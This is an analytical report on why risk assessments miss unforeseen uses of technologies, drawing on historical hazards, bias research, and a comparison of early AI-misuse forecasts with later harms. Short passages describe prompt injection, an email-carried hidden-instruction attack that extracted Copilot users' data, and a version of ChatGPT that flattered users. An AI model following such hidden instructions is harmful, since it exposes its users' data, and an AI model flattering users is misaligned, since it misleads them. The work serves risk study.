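
### Which failure is more common

The European Environment Agency, an EU body that supplies environmental information to governments, published Farman's history in 2001 as one of 14 case studies of hazards. The others include asbestos, benzene, overfishing and mad cow disease. The editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning appeared, what regulators and others did about it, what this cost or saved, and what people could learn. The agency's second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), asks similar questions about later cases. According to IISD (2013), a sustainable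 development institute, it has 20 more studies, including ones on lead in petrol, mercury poisoning and nanotechnology.

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the editors' chapter on the cases in the 2001 volume, distinguishes "institutional ignorance", in which decision-makers lack knowledge that others in society have, from "societal ignorance", in which nobody has it. It finds institutional ignorance in most of the cases and societal ignorance in many, with considerable overlap. Often the information existed well before regulators took decisive action, but it did not reach them or they discounted it. The volume's preface suggests that a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

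People ignored one danger of asbestos and missed another. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust consisted of sharp, jagged particles and that breathing it had proved harmful. The British government did not decide to ban white asbestos until a hundred years later. Asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a cancer that can take decades to appear, and the European Environment Agency classes that effect as unknown before 1959.

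Officials can also fail to look for a danger they could have found, as happened with BSE. Scientists identified the disease in British cattle in 1986. The government's early position depended on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves, and officials kept citing the absence of evidence that they did, although nobody was looking for any. Research to check this began only in 1989, and eventually showed that cows did pass it on.

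Among these cases, then, unheeded warnings seem to be more common than complete surprises. How far that applies to other technologies depends on how the editors chose the cases. They took well-known hazards whose effects were understood well enough to judge how governments had responded, which excluded any harm that scientists still haven't traced to its source. Asking every author to date the first credible warning also encouraged them to find one. The Agency acknowledges that most of the authors had taken part in the events they described, and that some had given the warnings themselves.

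All 14 cases are also false negatives, meaning hazards that governments and others at first regarded as harmless. The editors looked for false positives, in which precautions turned out to be unnecessary, and invited industry representatives to submit some. People suggested the "millennium bug" in computers and a ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea, but the editors found no cases they considered suitable. In the 2013 volume, the European Environment Agency's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examines the critics' claim that precaution leads governments to regulate minor or nonexistent risks. A collection of warnings that proved correct cannot show regulators what share of all warnings prove correct, which they need to know when deciding whether to act on one.

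### The argument from history

These cases, together with the misjudged markets that Rosenberg collected, suggest an argument about AI:

1. People who assessed earlier technologies missed important forms of use.
2. Those forms of use carried much of the harm.
3. The causes of those mistakes are still present when people assess AI.
4. Current AI threat models will therefore miss important forms of use too.

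The claim that assessors missed important forms of use can mean two things. If it means that nobody had thought of the use, it fits the spread of CFCs into spray cans reasonably well, although the spray can already existed on paper, but it does not fit suicide hijackings. If it means that the people responsible for safety left the use out of their working plans, it fits all three cases. The argument needs only this weaker meaning, because a plan that omits a use gives no protection against it, even if a novelist has described it. Clarke told the Commission that he owed his awareness of the danger from aircraft more to Tom Clancy's thrillers than to intelligence warnings.

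The claim about harm is the least secure. Spray cans support it, since they multiplied the releases. So does diethylstilbestrol, or DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed for conditions including menopausal symptoms and prostate cancer. From 1947 they also gave it to pregnant women, mistakenly believing that it prevented miscarriage. In 1971 researchers compared eight young women who had a rare vaginal cancer with 32 who did not. Seven of the eight had been exposed to DES before birth, and none of the 32 had. Use in pregnancy had put a new group at risk, the patients' children, whom nobody had thought of as taking the drug. Animal studies had linked DES to cancer as early as 1938, so this danger was not a complete surprise either.

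Much of the harm from asbestos came from people mining, weaving and installing it as its makers intended, and a perfect list of future uses would not have saved those workers. The break-ins Metcalfe reported also came through remote access, which the network was built to provide. Most harm from AI could likewise come from familiar uses whose effects people have misjudged, as with the flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025. Past cases show that unforeseen uses can cause very serious harm, but they do not establish what share of harm such uses usually cause.

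Several causes of the earlier mistakes seem to persist. The causes Rosenberg identified included crude first versions and missing complementary inventions, and always-on AI agents likewise became practical only after models improved and prices fell. Organizational causes also seem to persist. Before 2001 no agency was responsible for testing aircraft defenses against a hijacker who did not want to bargain, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most AI organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

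However, AI assessors have some advantages over the chemists who developed CFCs. Those chemists could not track the gas once it had left a can, while a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can usually see requests arriving and can change or withdraw the model. Many people are also now paid to think about how AI could go wrong, and hardly anyone did that for refrigerants in 1930. Assessors will probably still make mistakes, but the typical one will be to underrate a danger rather than overlook it. With so many scenarios in print, the harmful use may well be on somebody's list already, ranked low for a reason that seemed sensible, as suicide hijacking was in the FAA's 1999 paper.

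Even a moderate error rate makes it likely that current threat models will miss something important. Suppose, for illustration, that ten important new forms of use will appear over some period, and that assessors have an 80 percent chance of including each one in time. If the chances are independent, the probability that assessors catch all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The chances are unlikely to be independent, because assessors share assumptions. That makes a perfect record somewhat more likely, but it also makes assessors more likely to miss several uses together. The bolder conclusion, that most harm from AI will come through uses nobody planned for, depends on the claim about harm being true in general, which the historical cases do not establish.

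### Hindsight and better listening

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after an event has happened, that it was more predictable than it was. The Commission acknowledges this problem at the start of its chapter, citing Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of Pearl Harbor, on how much easier it is to pick out the signals that mattered after an attack. Flight training looks like an obvious sign to anyone who knows how the attacks took place, but an analyst in early 2001 would have had to pick it out from the signs of every other plot they could imagine.

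Hindsight bias makes warnings look clearer than they were, so it leads us to overestimate what people should have known. It has much less effect on judgments about what their plans left out, because the documents still exist. NORAD's planners did assume that hijacked aircraft would come from overseas, whether or not they deserve blame for it. Farman's question about 1965 helps counter the bias because answering it means working out what a competent assessor would have concluded from the evidence of the time. Postel's note also looks less like a prophecy when one reads it without thinking of modern spam.

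One could argue that the real lesson is to listen better, since people had described many of these dangers in advance. That seems right for Metcalfe's warning, and it applies to CFCs more than one might expect. Farman notes that in the late 1970s, atmospheric chlorine and bromine first reached the level that researchers conventionally treat as the start of significant ozone damage. If governments had stopped nearly all releases soon after 1974, they might have prevented much of the damage. Each year of delay had lasting effects because CFC-12, the refrigerant that Du Pont began making in 1930, has an atmospheric lifetime of about 100 years, which means that about 37 percent (e⁻¹) of any quantity released is still there a century later.

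Listening to warnings worked for CFCs only from 1974, after Lovelock had measured the gas and Molina and Rowland had asked where it went. Before the hijackings there were, if anything, too many warnings. An agency that acted on all of them would have exhausted itself on plots that did not exist, and choosing between them required a model of what attackers want. Better listening would add to AI threat models some uses that people outside the companies have already described. It would not uncover uses that no one has described, or help an assessor decide which of a thousand described uses to prepare for.

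*Twelve late lessons* argues that people knew enough about CFCs at the outset to be cautious, even without knowing anything about ozone. The chemicals were new to nature, lasted a long time and would spread everywhere, so any problem that developed would take many years to go away. A rule based on these properties would not depend on foresight or warnings, but it would have counted against CFCs the same stability that made them safe to keep in a kitchen.

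## Why people anchor on the uses they already know

In 1999, US aviation analysts wrote about suicide hijacking, but they judged the idea by what earlier hijackers had wanted, which was to bargain. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means staying too close to a starting point when making a judgment.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the standard demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who got a 10 and 45 among people who got a 65. The number was plainly irrelevant, yet paying people for accuracy did not reduce its effect.

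People can also anchor on a starting point they worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate the same product, written as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 for one group and in ascending order for the other. Five seconds is enough for a few multiplications, so students had to guess the rest. The median guess was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Someone who works out the dangers of a chatbot and then adjusts for agents is similarly extrapolating from the easy part.

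Anchoring has held up well in replications. In 2014 the Many Labs project, in which dozens of research groups repeated well-known experiments, asked thousands of people four anchoring questions from an earlier study and found larger effects than that study had.

### Two neighboring mistakes

Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that Americans judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which actually killed about 11 times as many people. Coverage in the two newspapers the paper examined had a similar bias toward violent deaths. The paper also cites a 1962 study of people living on flood plains, who treated the worst flood they had recently experienced as roughly the worst that could happen. Robert Kates, the geographer who ran the study, blamed this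 on an inability to "conceptualize floods that have never occurred".

The psychologist Karl Duncker devised the standard test of functional fixedness, the habit of overlooking a familiar thing's other uses. In its common version, people receive a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and have to attach the candle to a wall. They can do it by emptying the box, tacking it to the wall and standing the candle in it. People find this solution more often when the box is already empty, because a box full of tacks looks more like a container than a possible shelf.

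Anchoring best describes a chatbot-centred threat model written today. Its writers already know about always-on agents, but they probably start with a conversation, add a few lines about tools, and leave the rest unchanged, including a refusal rate measured in a chat window. This is an analogy, since Tversky and Kahneman studied numerical estimates, but in both cases people adjust in the right direction and stop too soon.

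For uses that do not exist yet, functional fixedness is a better explanation than anchoring, because people cannot adjust toward a use they have not imagined. Availability has more to do with which harms an assessor remembers once the form of use is settled. For example, a widely reported chatbot scandal is easier to recall than a little-publicized loss of files.

### The car that would not start

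Risk assessors often work from a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can fail into branches. In an experiment first published in 1978, Slovic and colleagues tested whether people notice when branches are missing.

In one experiment, students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start and estimated how many of the delays came from each cause. One group saw a tree of causes with six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch was labeled "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with only three named branches and the same final category. The instructions told everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

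When a branch disappears from the diagram, its share should move to "all other problems". If the full-tree group gave 39 percent to three branches and 8 percent to "other", people who did not see those branches should have given "other" about 47 percent.

| Who judged | Tree | Share given to "other" | Share consistent with the full-tree answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | Full | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Without starting, ignition and mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
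| 26 students | Without battery, fuel and other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | Full | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Without starting, ignition and mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the missing share went to the causes that were still listed. For instance, among students who saw the first pruned tree, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures as a whole to be less likely. A shorter list therefore seems to make people see less danger overall, as well as attribute too much of it to the listed causes.

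The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as laypeople to what was missing. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share into "other", compared with 16 percent for students looking at the same tree. The groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

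The figures in the last column come from other people's judgments, not repair records. The experiment therefore can't show which group was most accurate, only that the groups' answers were inconsistent.

### Does the effect hold up?

Doctors make the same mistake. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them divided 100 percent among two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave the last category 50 percent. The other half had three more named diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis, and gave those three plus "none of the above" a total of 69 percent. The two figures should have matched because they cover the same possibilities.

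The wording also affected what people said they would do. Redelmeier and colleagues described the same patient, who had a fever and headache, to 148 medical students and asked whether they would order a brain scan. Twenty percent said yes when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, compared with 32 percent when it also named four more serious possibilities.

Psychologists disagree about why people give "other" causes a low share in a fault tree. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations and found that the main one was availability, meaning that people fail to think of causes the tree does not name. Unclear categories also contributed. Russo and Kolzow found no sign that people gave "other" a low share because they trusted whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

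Fox and Clemen's *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) offers an explanation closer to anchoring, in which people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. The starting share is about 14 percent with seven categories and 25 percent with four, which is 1.75 times as much. One group of students in the car experiment raised "other" by a factor of about 1.8. The group that saw the second pruned tree raised it by a factor of 2.9, so equal starting shares cannot fully explain the results. Fox and Clemen found that knowledge of the subject reduces the bias, but that even leading experts in decision analysis show it.

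The most careful recent test examined a closely related effect. The question "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" invites people to start from a probability of one half, since it either will or won't be. Asking which day will be hottest invites them to start from one seventh. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated, with 603 Americans, four studies of such questions from a 2003 paper. They mostly reproduced the original results, though the effects were weaker. They found no consistent support for the effect in one of the judgment questions, or in the study where people chose between two options instead of stating a probability. They also describe one failed and one successful attempt to repeat a related experiment in which people choose candies from several bowls.

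The evidence that a list distorts people's estimates is generally good, but there is more limited evidence that it distorts their decisions. The only evidence on decisions cited here is the medical students' brain scans and a choice experiment that did not replicate well.

### A list that ends in "other"

Consider a risk list with three entries: cyberattack, biological weapons, and other. Cyberattack and biological weapons are common entries in AI companies' safety frameworks.

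Suppose, using invented numbers, that assessors with a longer list would attribute 25 percent of the expected harm from AI to cyberattacks, 15 percent to biological weapons, 55 percent to five other named categories, such as fraud and accidents caused by agents, and 5 percent to "other". On the short list, which names only cyberattacks and biological weapons, a consistent assessor would put 60 percent under "other". If assessors moved the same fraction of the missing 55 percent to "other" as the people in the car experiment did, they would put between 14 percent (the less sensitive group of students) and 27 percent (the mechanics) there. Cyberattacks and biological weapons would then seem to account for most of the expected harm, although the same assessors would attribute only 40 percent to them on the longer list.

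The example understates the difficulty of anticipating new AI uses, because Slovic and colleagues knew which five categories they had cut from the tree and could have put them back. For a use that nobody has invented, there is no complete tree to compare with, and experts' experience would not help.

Even with a correct figure for "other", an engineer would not know what to build. The entry has no asset, actor, pathway or safeguard in a threat model, so a company cannot test for it the way it tests whether a model gives dangerous biology instructions. The figure could still help the company decide how much to spend on looking for missing risks, or on precautions that do not depend on the use.

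A list can also appear to cover a threat that nobody has tested. The theft of the accountant's tax returns counts as a cyberattack, so it falls under that heading. But if every test under the heading involves a person asking a chatbot for malicious code, nobody has examined an agent that follows instructions hidden in an email. To fix this, the assessor would have to ask which forms of use the tests cover under each heading, rather than add more headings.

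### What helps

Telling people to be fair does little to reduce bias. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies with opposite conclusions. The students' evaluations were no less one-sided when they were asked to be as objective as possible, but they were less one-sided when the students were asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues later found a similar effect for anchoring. German car experts estimated the value of a used car after hearing a high or a low price, and the price influenced them less if they first had to give reasons why it might be wrong.

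An assessor can reverse each assumption about use in a threat model. If the assumptions are that a person starts every action and reads the output before it takes effect, the assessor considers a system that starts on its own and whose output takes effect unread. Reversing the assumptions about access and running time as well produces a description very like an always-on agent, without any forecast that one will exist. However, the assessor cannot reverse an assumption that nobody has noticed.

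In a premortem, a technique popularized by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. The idea draws on 1989 experiments in which people gave more reasons for an event when told it had definitely happened. The experiments measured how many reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct. A later study of student volunteers found that a premortem lowered confidence in a plan more than listing its pros and cons did. That is useful for an overconfident team, but a team can lose confidence without finding the danger that matters.

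Stronger evidence supports having people list ideas alone before they meet. In 1987 Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe reviewed 22 experiments that compared groups talking together with the same number of people working separately. The people working separately produced more ideas in 18 of them. People in a group wait their turn, and they forget or drop ideas while they listen. Working alone should also keep the first speaker's example from becoming everyone's starting point. But it won't help much if all the participants use the same chatbot at work and already think of it the same way.

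To reduce functional fixedness, Tony McCaffrey trained people in 2012 to break an object into parts and describe each part without mentioning a use. For example, they described a candle's wick as a length of string and then as a bundle of fibers. They solved about two-thirds more problems than people without the training. Described this way, a chatbot is a program that accepts text from any source and produces text that any other program can act on. This description does not assume that a person writes the input or reads the output. Published experiments have not tested whether the training helps people find dangerous uses of AI.

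For long lists, Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking, which means replacing a broad category with specific possibilities. Unpacking reliably raises the probability people assign to the category, but can raise it too far. Redelmeier and colleagues asked four groups of specialists about the same heart patient, and each group judged the probability of one of four possible outcomes. Exactly one outcome had to occur, but the average probabilities added up to 164 percent. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains that a specific description brings more supporting evidence to mind than a general one, whether or not the event is likely. Slovic and colleagues give an example from the early debate over genetic engineering, when scientists came to regret raising hypothetical dangers as the public began to treat them as real. If Fox and Clemen are right about equal shares, splitting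 "other" into three vague headings would also increase its total without adding any information.

Some plausible remedies have little evidence to support them. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the way a question divides the possibilities still affected untrained people's answers when they could give a range instead of a single number. Slovic and colleagues found that ranges are also often far too narrow. When people set limits they thought had a 98 percent chance of containing the true value, it fell outside them 20 to 50 percent of the time. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Risk Identification*, Emmons (2018) proposed a checklist against anchoring and other biases and validated it by surveying experts. The survey can show that experts think the checklist would help, but not that people who use it find more risks.

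### When a narrow focus is reasonable

A team may have good reasons to test mainly for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The possible harm is severe, the tests exist, and the results can change a decision about releasing a model. An hour spent on a risk the team can measure may prevent more harm than an hour spent guessing about one it can't, even if the unmeasured risks are larger in total. How to divide the work therefore depends on how much more work on each risk would achieve, as well as on the size of the risk.

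Focusing on known uses becomes a bias when the team forgets that it chose to do so. A team can defend spending most of its time on the uses it has listed because it knows how to test them, even if it thinks 60 percent of the danger lies outside the list. Its estimate is biased, though, if it puts only 20 percent outside the list because the form had two headings and a small box marked "other".

A company could check which kind of team it has by repeating the car experiment on its own staff. Half would receive the official risk list, and half would receive a longer one. Each group would divide 100 points among the entries. If the first group did not give "other" enough extra points to cover the risks missing from its list, the official list would be shaping the company's view of the danger, even if there were good reasons for writing it that way.

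## Forecasts of AI misuse compared with what followed

Brundage, Avin and colleagues published the best-known early forecast of AI misuse, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in February 2018, long enough ago to compare with events. They asked how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI that already existed or could plausibly exist within five years. The 26 authors came from universities, nonprofit groups, a security company and OpenAI.

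### The 2018 report

The project began with a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics gave talks focused on neglected risks, and participants then discussed possible attacks and defenses in small groups. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which defenses seemed useful and practical. The lead authors drafted the report and sent it to all the attendees and to outside experts.

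Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack, so they reasoned mainly from general properties of AI. A trained system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and its owner can run many copies of it. In spear phishing, for example, a fraudster writes a deceptive message tailored to one victim. Only wealthy victims are worth the effort if researching each one takes a day, but almost anyone becomes worth targeting if a program can do the research for a few cents. The researchers expected AI to expand existing threats in this way, to create new ones, and to make attacks more effective, better targeted and harder to trace.

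The report illustrated its argument with short stories, and three of its writers chose four of them for OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018). In the first, an AI system learns from a security administrator's online profile that she likes model trains, and criminals use a fake model train brochure to steal her password. In the second, criminals use machine learning to find software flaws and extort money from tens of millions of people. In the third, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb slips in among a ministry's own robots and kills the finance minister. In the fourth, police detain a man after a prediction system flags him for posting angry messages and buying smoke bombs for a protest.

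The robot and the malicious software in these stories run for long periods with nobody checking each step, much as an always-on agent does. None of the stories involves a person typing requests to a chatbot. Chatbots were not yet the usual way to use AI in 2018, so forecasters had less reason to start from them. Threat models probably began to centre on chatbots later, after ChatGPT made this way of using AI widely familiar.

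Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate attacks, not accidents or indirect effects such as mass unemployment. They wrote that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that "other malicious uses will undoubtedly be invented that we do not currently foresee". They attached no probabilities to the scenarios, so we can check how well their examples covered later harms, but not whether their confidence was justified.

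### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the focus on disinformation

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing. It added that there might be others it could not anticipate. It held back the full model and released larger versions in stages during 2019.

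Many academics thought the danger from GPT-2 was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt (Fortune, 2025). The model's performance gave them some support. On well-known topics such as Brexit, it produced reasonable text about half the time, so a propagandist would need two attempts on average for each usable passage, and someone would have to read all the output.

Jack Clark, who helped write the announcement, reconsidered the decision in *GPT2, Five Years On*. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) highlights Clark's comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. Willison notes that by 2024, training a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20.

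OpenAI's researchers made a more precise forecast in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3. The paper has a longer list of possible misuses, including fraudulent academic essays and abuse of legal and governmental processes. The researchers had also monitored forums where people discussed misinformation, malware and computer fraud, and found talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly when language models were in the news, but no successful deployments. They judged that the threat from these less skilled groups was not immediate, but that a significant improvement in reliability could change this.

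The reason given for this forecast was that a person still had to check the output. Suppose a bot posts 1,000 messages a day and 1 percent are gibberish. Someone has to read all 1,000 to find the ten bad ones. The forecast would be out of date if people no longer had to do this checking, so it gives later assessors something to watch for, which a list of possible misuses does not.

Much of the outside research concerned propaganda. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, tested whether GPT-3 could imitate violent extremists. The researchers had needed a large collection of real manifestos and 10 to 12 hours of training to get convincing ones from GPT-2, but GPT-3 needed only a few examples in the prompt. They thought OpenAI's safeguards were strong but that extremists would probably succeed with a copycat model that had no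 safeguards.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared GPT-3 with the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organization behind a disinformation campaign during the 2016 US election. That campaign relied on hundreds of people, according to CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) reports that the researchers concluded no existing system could replace the whole agency, but found the combination of GPT-3 and skilled operators alarming. OpenAI then helped organize a workshop on the subject in October 2021, which led to a further report, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023).

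### What OpenAI met in practice

OpenAI had meanwhile been selling access to GPT-3 since June 2020 through an API, which lets other companies build the model into their own software. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes OpenAI's experience. Miles Brundage, the lead author of the 2018 report, was one of its writers.

The company had paid particular attention to influence operations, which are organized and usually covert attempts to sway public opinion. It first aimed its rules and detection systems at dangers that research had suggested, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its code-writing model. It then detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam promoting dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

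OpenAI said it had not anticipated some of these abuses, and had anticipated others but not how common they would be. It did not say which were which. Its 2019 list included spam, so the medical promotions were probably among those that were more common than it expected.

The company also admitted that it had sometimes been slow to act because it had no clear policy on the kind of misuse involved. When it first worked on GPT-3, it thought of the model as an internal research tool and filtered toxic material from the training data less aggressively than it might have. Existing academic tests were little help because they often did not reflect the misuse it was seeing.

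The review is good evidence that OpenAI's priorities differed from the abuse it later caught, but weaker evidence that the danger from influence operations was low. It gives no count for each kind of abuse, and a state agency would presumably hide its activity better than someone advertising miracle cures. OpenAI had also started with a small group of users and reviewed what they planned to build. Propagandists may have stayed away because the company was looking for them, in which case the forecast would have helped prevent the misuse it predicted.

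### The cap on output length

One of OpenAI's early safeguards was a maximum length for the text GPT-3 could generate. The company set this limit because people had written long misleading articles by hand in earlier influence operations, and a model that could produce such articles cheaply seemed an obvious danger.

OpenAI later ran a pilot study of long-form generation and found that its limits on output length had little effect on violations of its policies. It came to believe that short content might be the greater risk, because short posts can amplify a misleading story or make it seem popular.

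A cap on output length would have missed the fake comments, because a thousand comments of 30 words each add up to 30,000 words but individually fit under a 100-word limit. A propagandist who wanted a long article could have asked for it a paragraph at a time. The cap would have restricted legitimate customers who needed long documents, and might never have affected the person writing fake comments.

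As in the anchoring described earlier, OpenAI started from a form of propaganda that people already produced by hand and assumed that AI would produce more of it. But by saving labor, AI can also make practical what was once too tedious to do on a large scale, such as inventing a crowd of commenters.

OpenAI described the pilot in a footnote, without figures, and said elsewhere that it worked on such studies with a small number of customers, who probably did not include covert propagandists. Counting policy violations also does not measure harm, since one successful fake article could matter more than many crude posts. The pilot therefore gives a good reason to doubt the cap, but it does not establish that short text is more dangerous, and OpenAI said only that it "could be".

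### Eight harms and their forecasts

Impersonation followed the forecasts closely. Brundage and colleagues had suggested that a chatbot might eventually pose as another person in a video chat. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues. Forecasts of essay fraud were also clearly right. In a 2025 survey by Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute, 18 percent of undergraduates said they had put AI-generated text directly into their work.

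Automated hacking took longer to arrive than many specialists expected. In their 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues cited a survey of people at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62 percent expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Attackers did begin using AI for parts of their work, but a campaign run largely by AI took longer to appear. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about 30 organizations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. This was more than two years after the end of the five-year period that the 2018 report covered.

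AI was also used in influence operations, but with less effect than people had feared. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert operations in three months, and that none seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using its models. The operations had used the models to generate both short comments and longer articles, so neither OpenAI's original view of the danger nor its revised one was wholly right.

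The 2018 report misjudged who the typical victim of fabricated video would be. Its scenario concerned state leaders who appear to make inflammatory remarks. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted nearly 15,000 deepfakes, or AI-altered videos, online, and 96 percent were pornographic. Predicting this abuse would not have required much foresight, since it was already in the news in December 2017, two months before the report came out. By January 2026 the abuse had become easy enough that Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualized images of real people made with its chatbot, Grok.

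It is harder to judge whether Brundage and colleagues foresaw hidden instructions, the method the stranger used against the accountant. They predicted that attackers would exploit weaknesses in AI systems, and gave the example of a stop sign with a few altered pixels, which a person would still recognize but a driverless car might not. In June 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract a user's data by sending a single email with hidden instructions, without the user clicking on anything. Language models in early 2018 were poor at following written instructions, so this attack depended on a later improvement that also made the models useful.

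Emotional dependence fell outside the 2018 report's scope because it needs no attacker. Its closest scenario was a chatbot that wins a victim's trust on behalf of a criminal. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be about 1.2 million people out of 800 million. Decades before the report, Joseph Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily people confided in ELIZA, the chatbot he built in the 1960s.

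| Harm | Nearest forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | A fake person in a video chat (2018) | Arup loses about $25 million (2024) | Foreseen in kind |
| Essay fraud | Fraudulent academic essays (2020) | 18 percent of UK undergraduates surveyed put AI text in their work (2025) | Foreseen in kind |
| Automated hacking | AI finds flaws and adapts to defenses (2018) | AI does most of the work in a spying campaign (2025) | Foreseen but misjudged in timing |
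| Influence operations | Mass-produced disinformation (2018–2020) | Five operations disrupted, with little audience gained (2024) | Foreseen but misjudged in scale |
| Spam for dubious medical products | Automated spam (2019) | More prominent in practice than in OpenAI's early assessments (2022) | Foreseen but misjudged in scale |
| Sexual deepfakes | Faked video of state leaders (2018) | 96 percent of deepfakes counted are pornographic (2019); Ofcom investigates X (2026) | Foreseen but misjudged in scale |
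| Instructions hidden in content | Altered images that fool a classifier (2018) | One email could extract a Copilot user's data (2025) | Not foreseen |
| Emotional dependence | A chatbot that gains trust for a criminal (2018) | 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show heightened attachment (2025) | Not foreseen |

The verdicts on scale could change, since one effective propaganda campaign would make the early warnings about influence operations look better.

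### How the breadth of a category decides the score

The forecasters' score depends on how an assessor matches the same forecasts to the same events. They get six out of eight if the assessor counts every harm they named in some form, but two if the forecasts must also have roughly the right scale and timing. Broader categories can raise the score to eight, because "attackers will exploit weaknesses in AI systems" covers hidden instructions and "people will trust chatbots too much" covers emotional dependence.

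In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) offer a way to score forecasts less arbitrarily. They expect actual misuse to differ from what researchers predict, partly because analysts tend to assume that adversaries will act as the analysts themselves would. In the 1980s, for example, US officials worried that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide their activities. "Encryption will help our enemies" would count as a good forecast, but a defense built against Soviet intruders would not have addressed criminals' use of encryption.

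Goldstein and Sastry separate three questions about observed misuse: what people do with the system, who does it, and how often. For sexual deepfakes, the 2018 scenario was right about the technique but wrong about the typical use and victim. In 2019, OpenAI correctly anticipated medical spam but misjudged how often it would happen.

For someone designing safeguards, two abuses belong in the same category if the same measure would stop both. Brundage and colleagues hoped for a general way to authenticate recordings and detect forgeries. Such a method could protect voters from a fake speech, which does damage only if people believe it. A fake sexual image can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake, so proving the forgery leaves much of the harm. Similarly, training a car to recognize altered stop signs would not stop an email assistant from following a stranger's instructions.

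By this standard, the early forecasters did worse than their list of categories suggests but better than a count of two might imply. Someone who took the video-chat scenario seriously could have required staff to confirm large payments by calling a known number, and such a rule might have prevented Arup's loss. The warning about automated hacking was useful despite its timing, because companies lost little by fixing their software early.

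Broad forecasts also gave people a reason to start looking for misuse. OpenAI built its detection systems with political content and malware in mind, then adapted them to the abuses it encountered. A company with no forecast might have had no such systems to adapt. The output cap was less useful because it depended on the forecast being right about the length of the text, and it was wrong.

In one respect, the table probably makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. It starts from harms that occurred and looks back for a matching prediction, so it omits the exploding cleaning robot and any other scenario that may have diverted attention from likelier dangers. A fairer test would score every scenario in the 2018 report, as Albright's panel did with Kahn and Wiener's list. Even that test would reveal little about harms like emotional dependence, which the report excluded from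 its scope.

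## Company safety frameworks and risks outside their lists

Like the 2018 forecasters, AI companies choose what to leave out of their safety frameworks, and they may not test for those risks before releasing a model. Companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and twelve had done so by late 2025. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, so gaps in them now matter to lawmakers too.

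### From a test result to a safeguard

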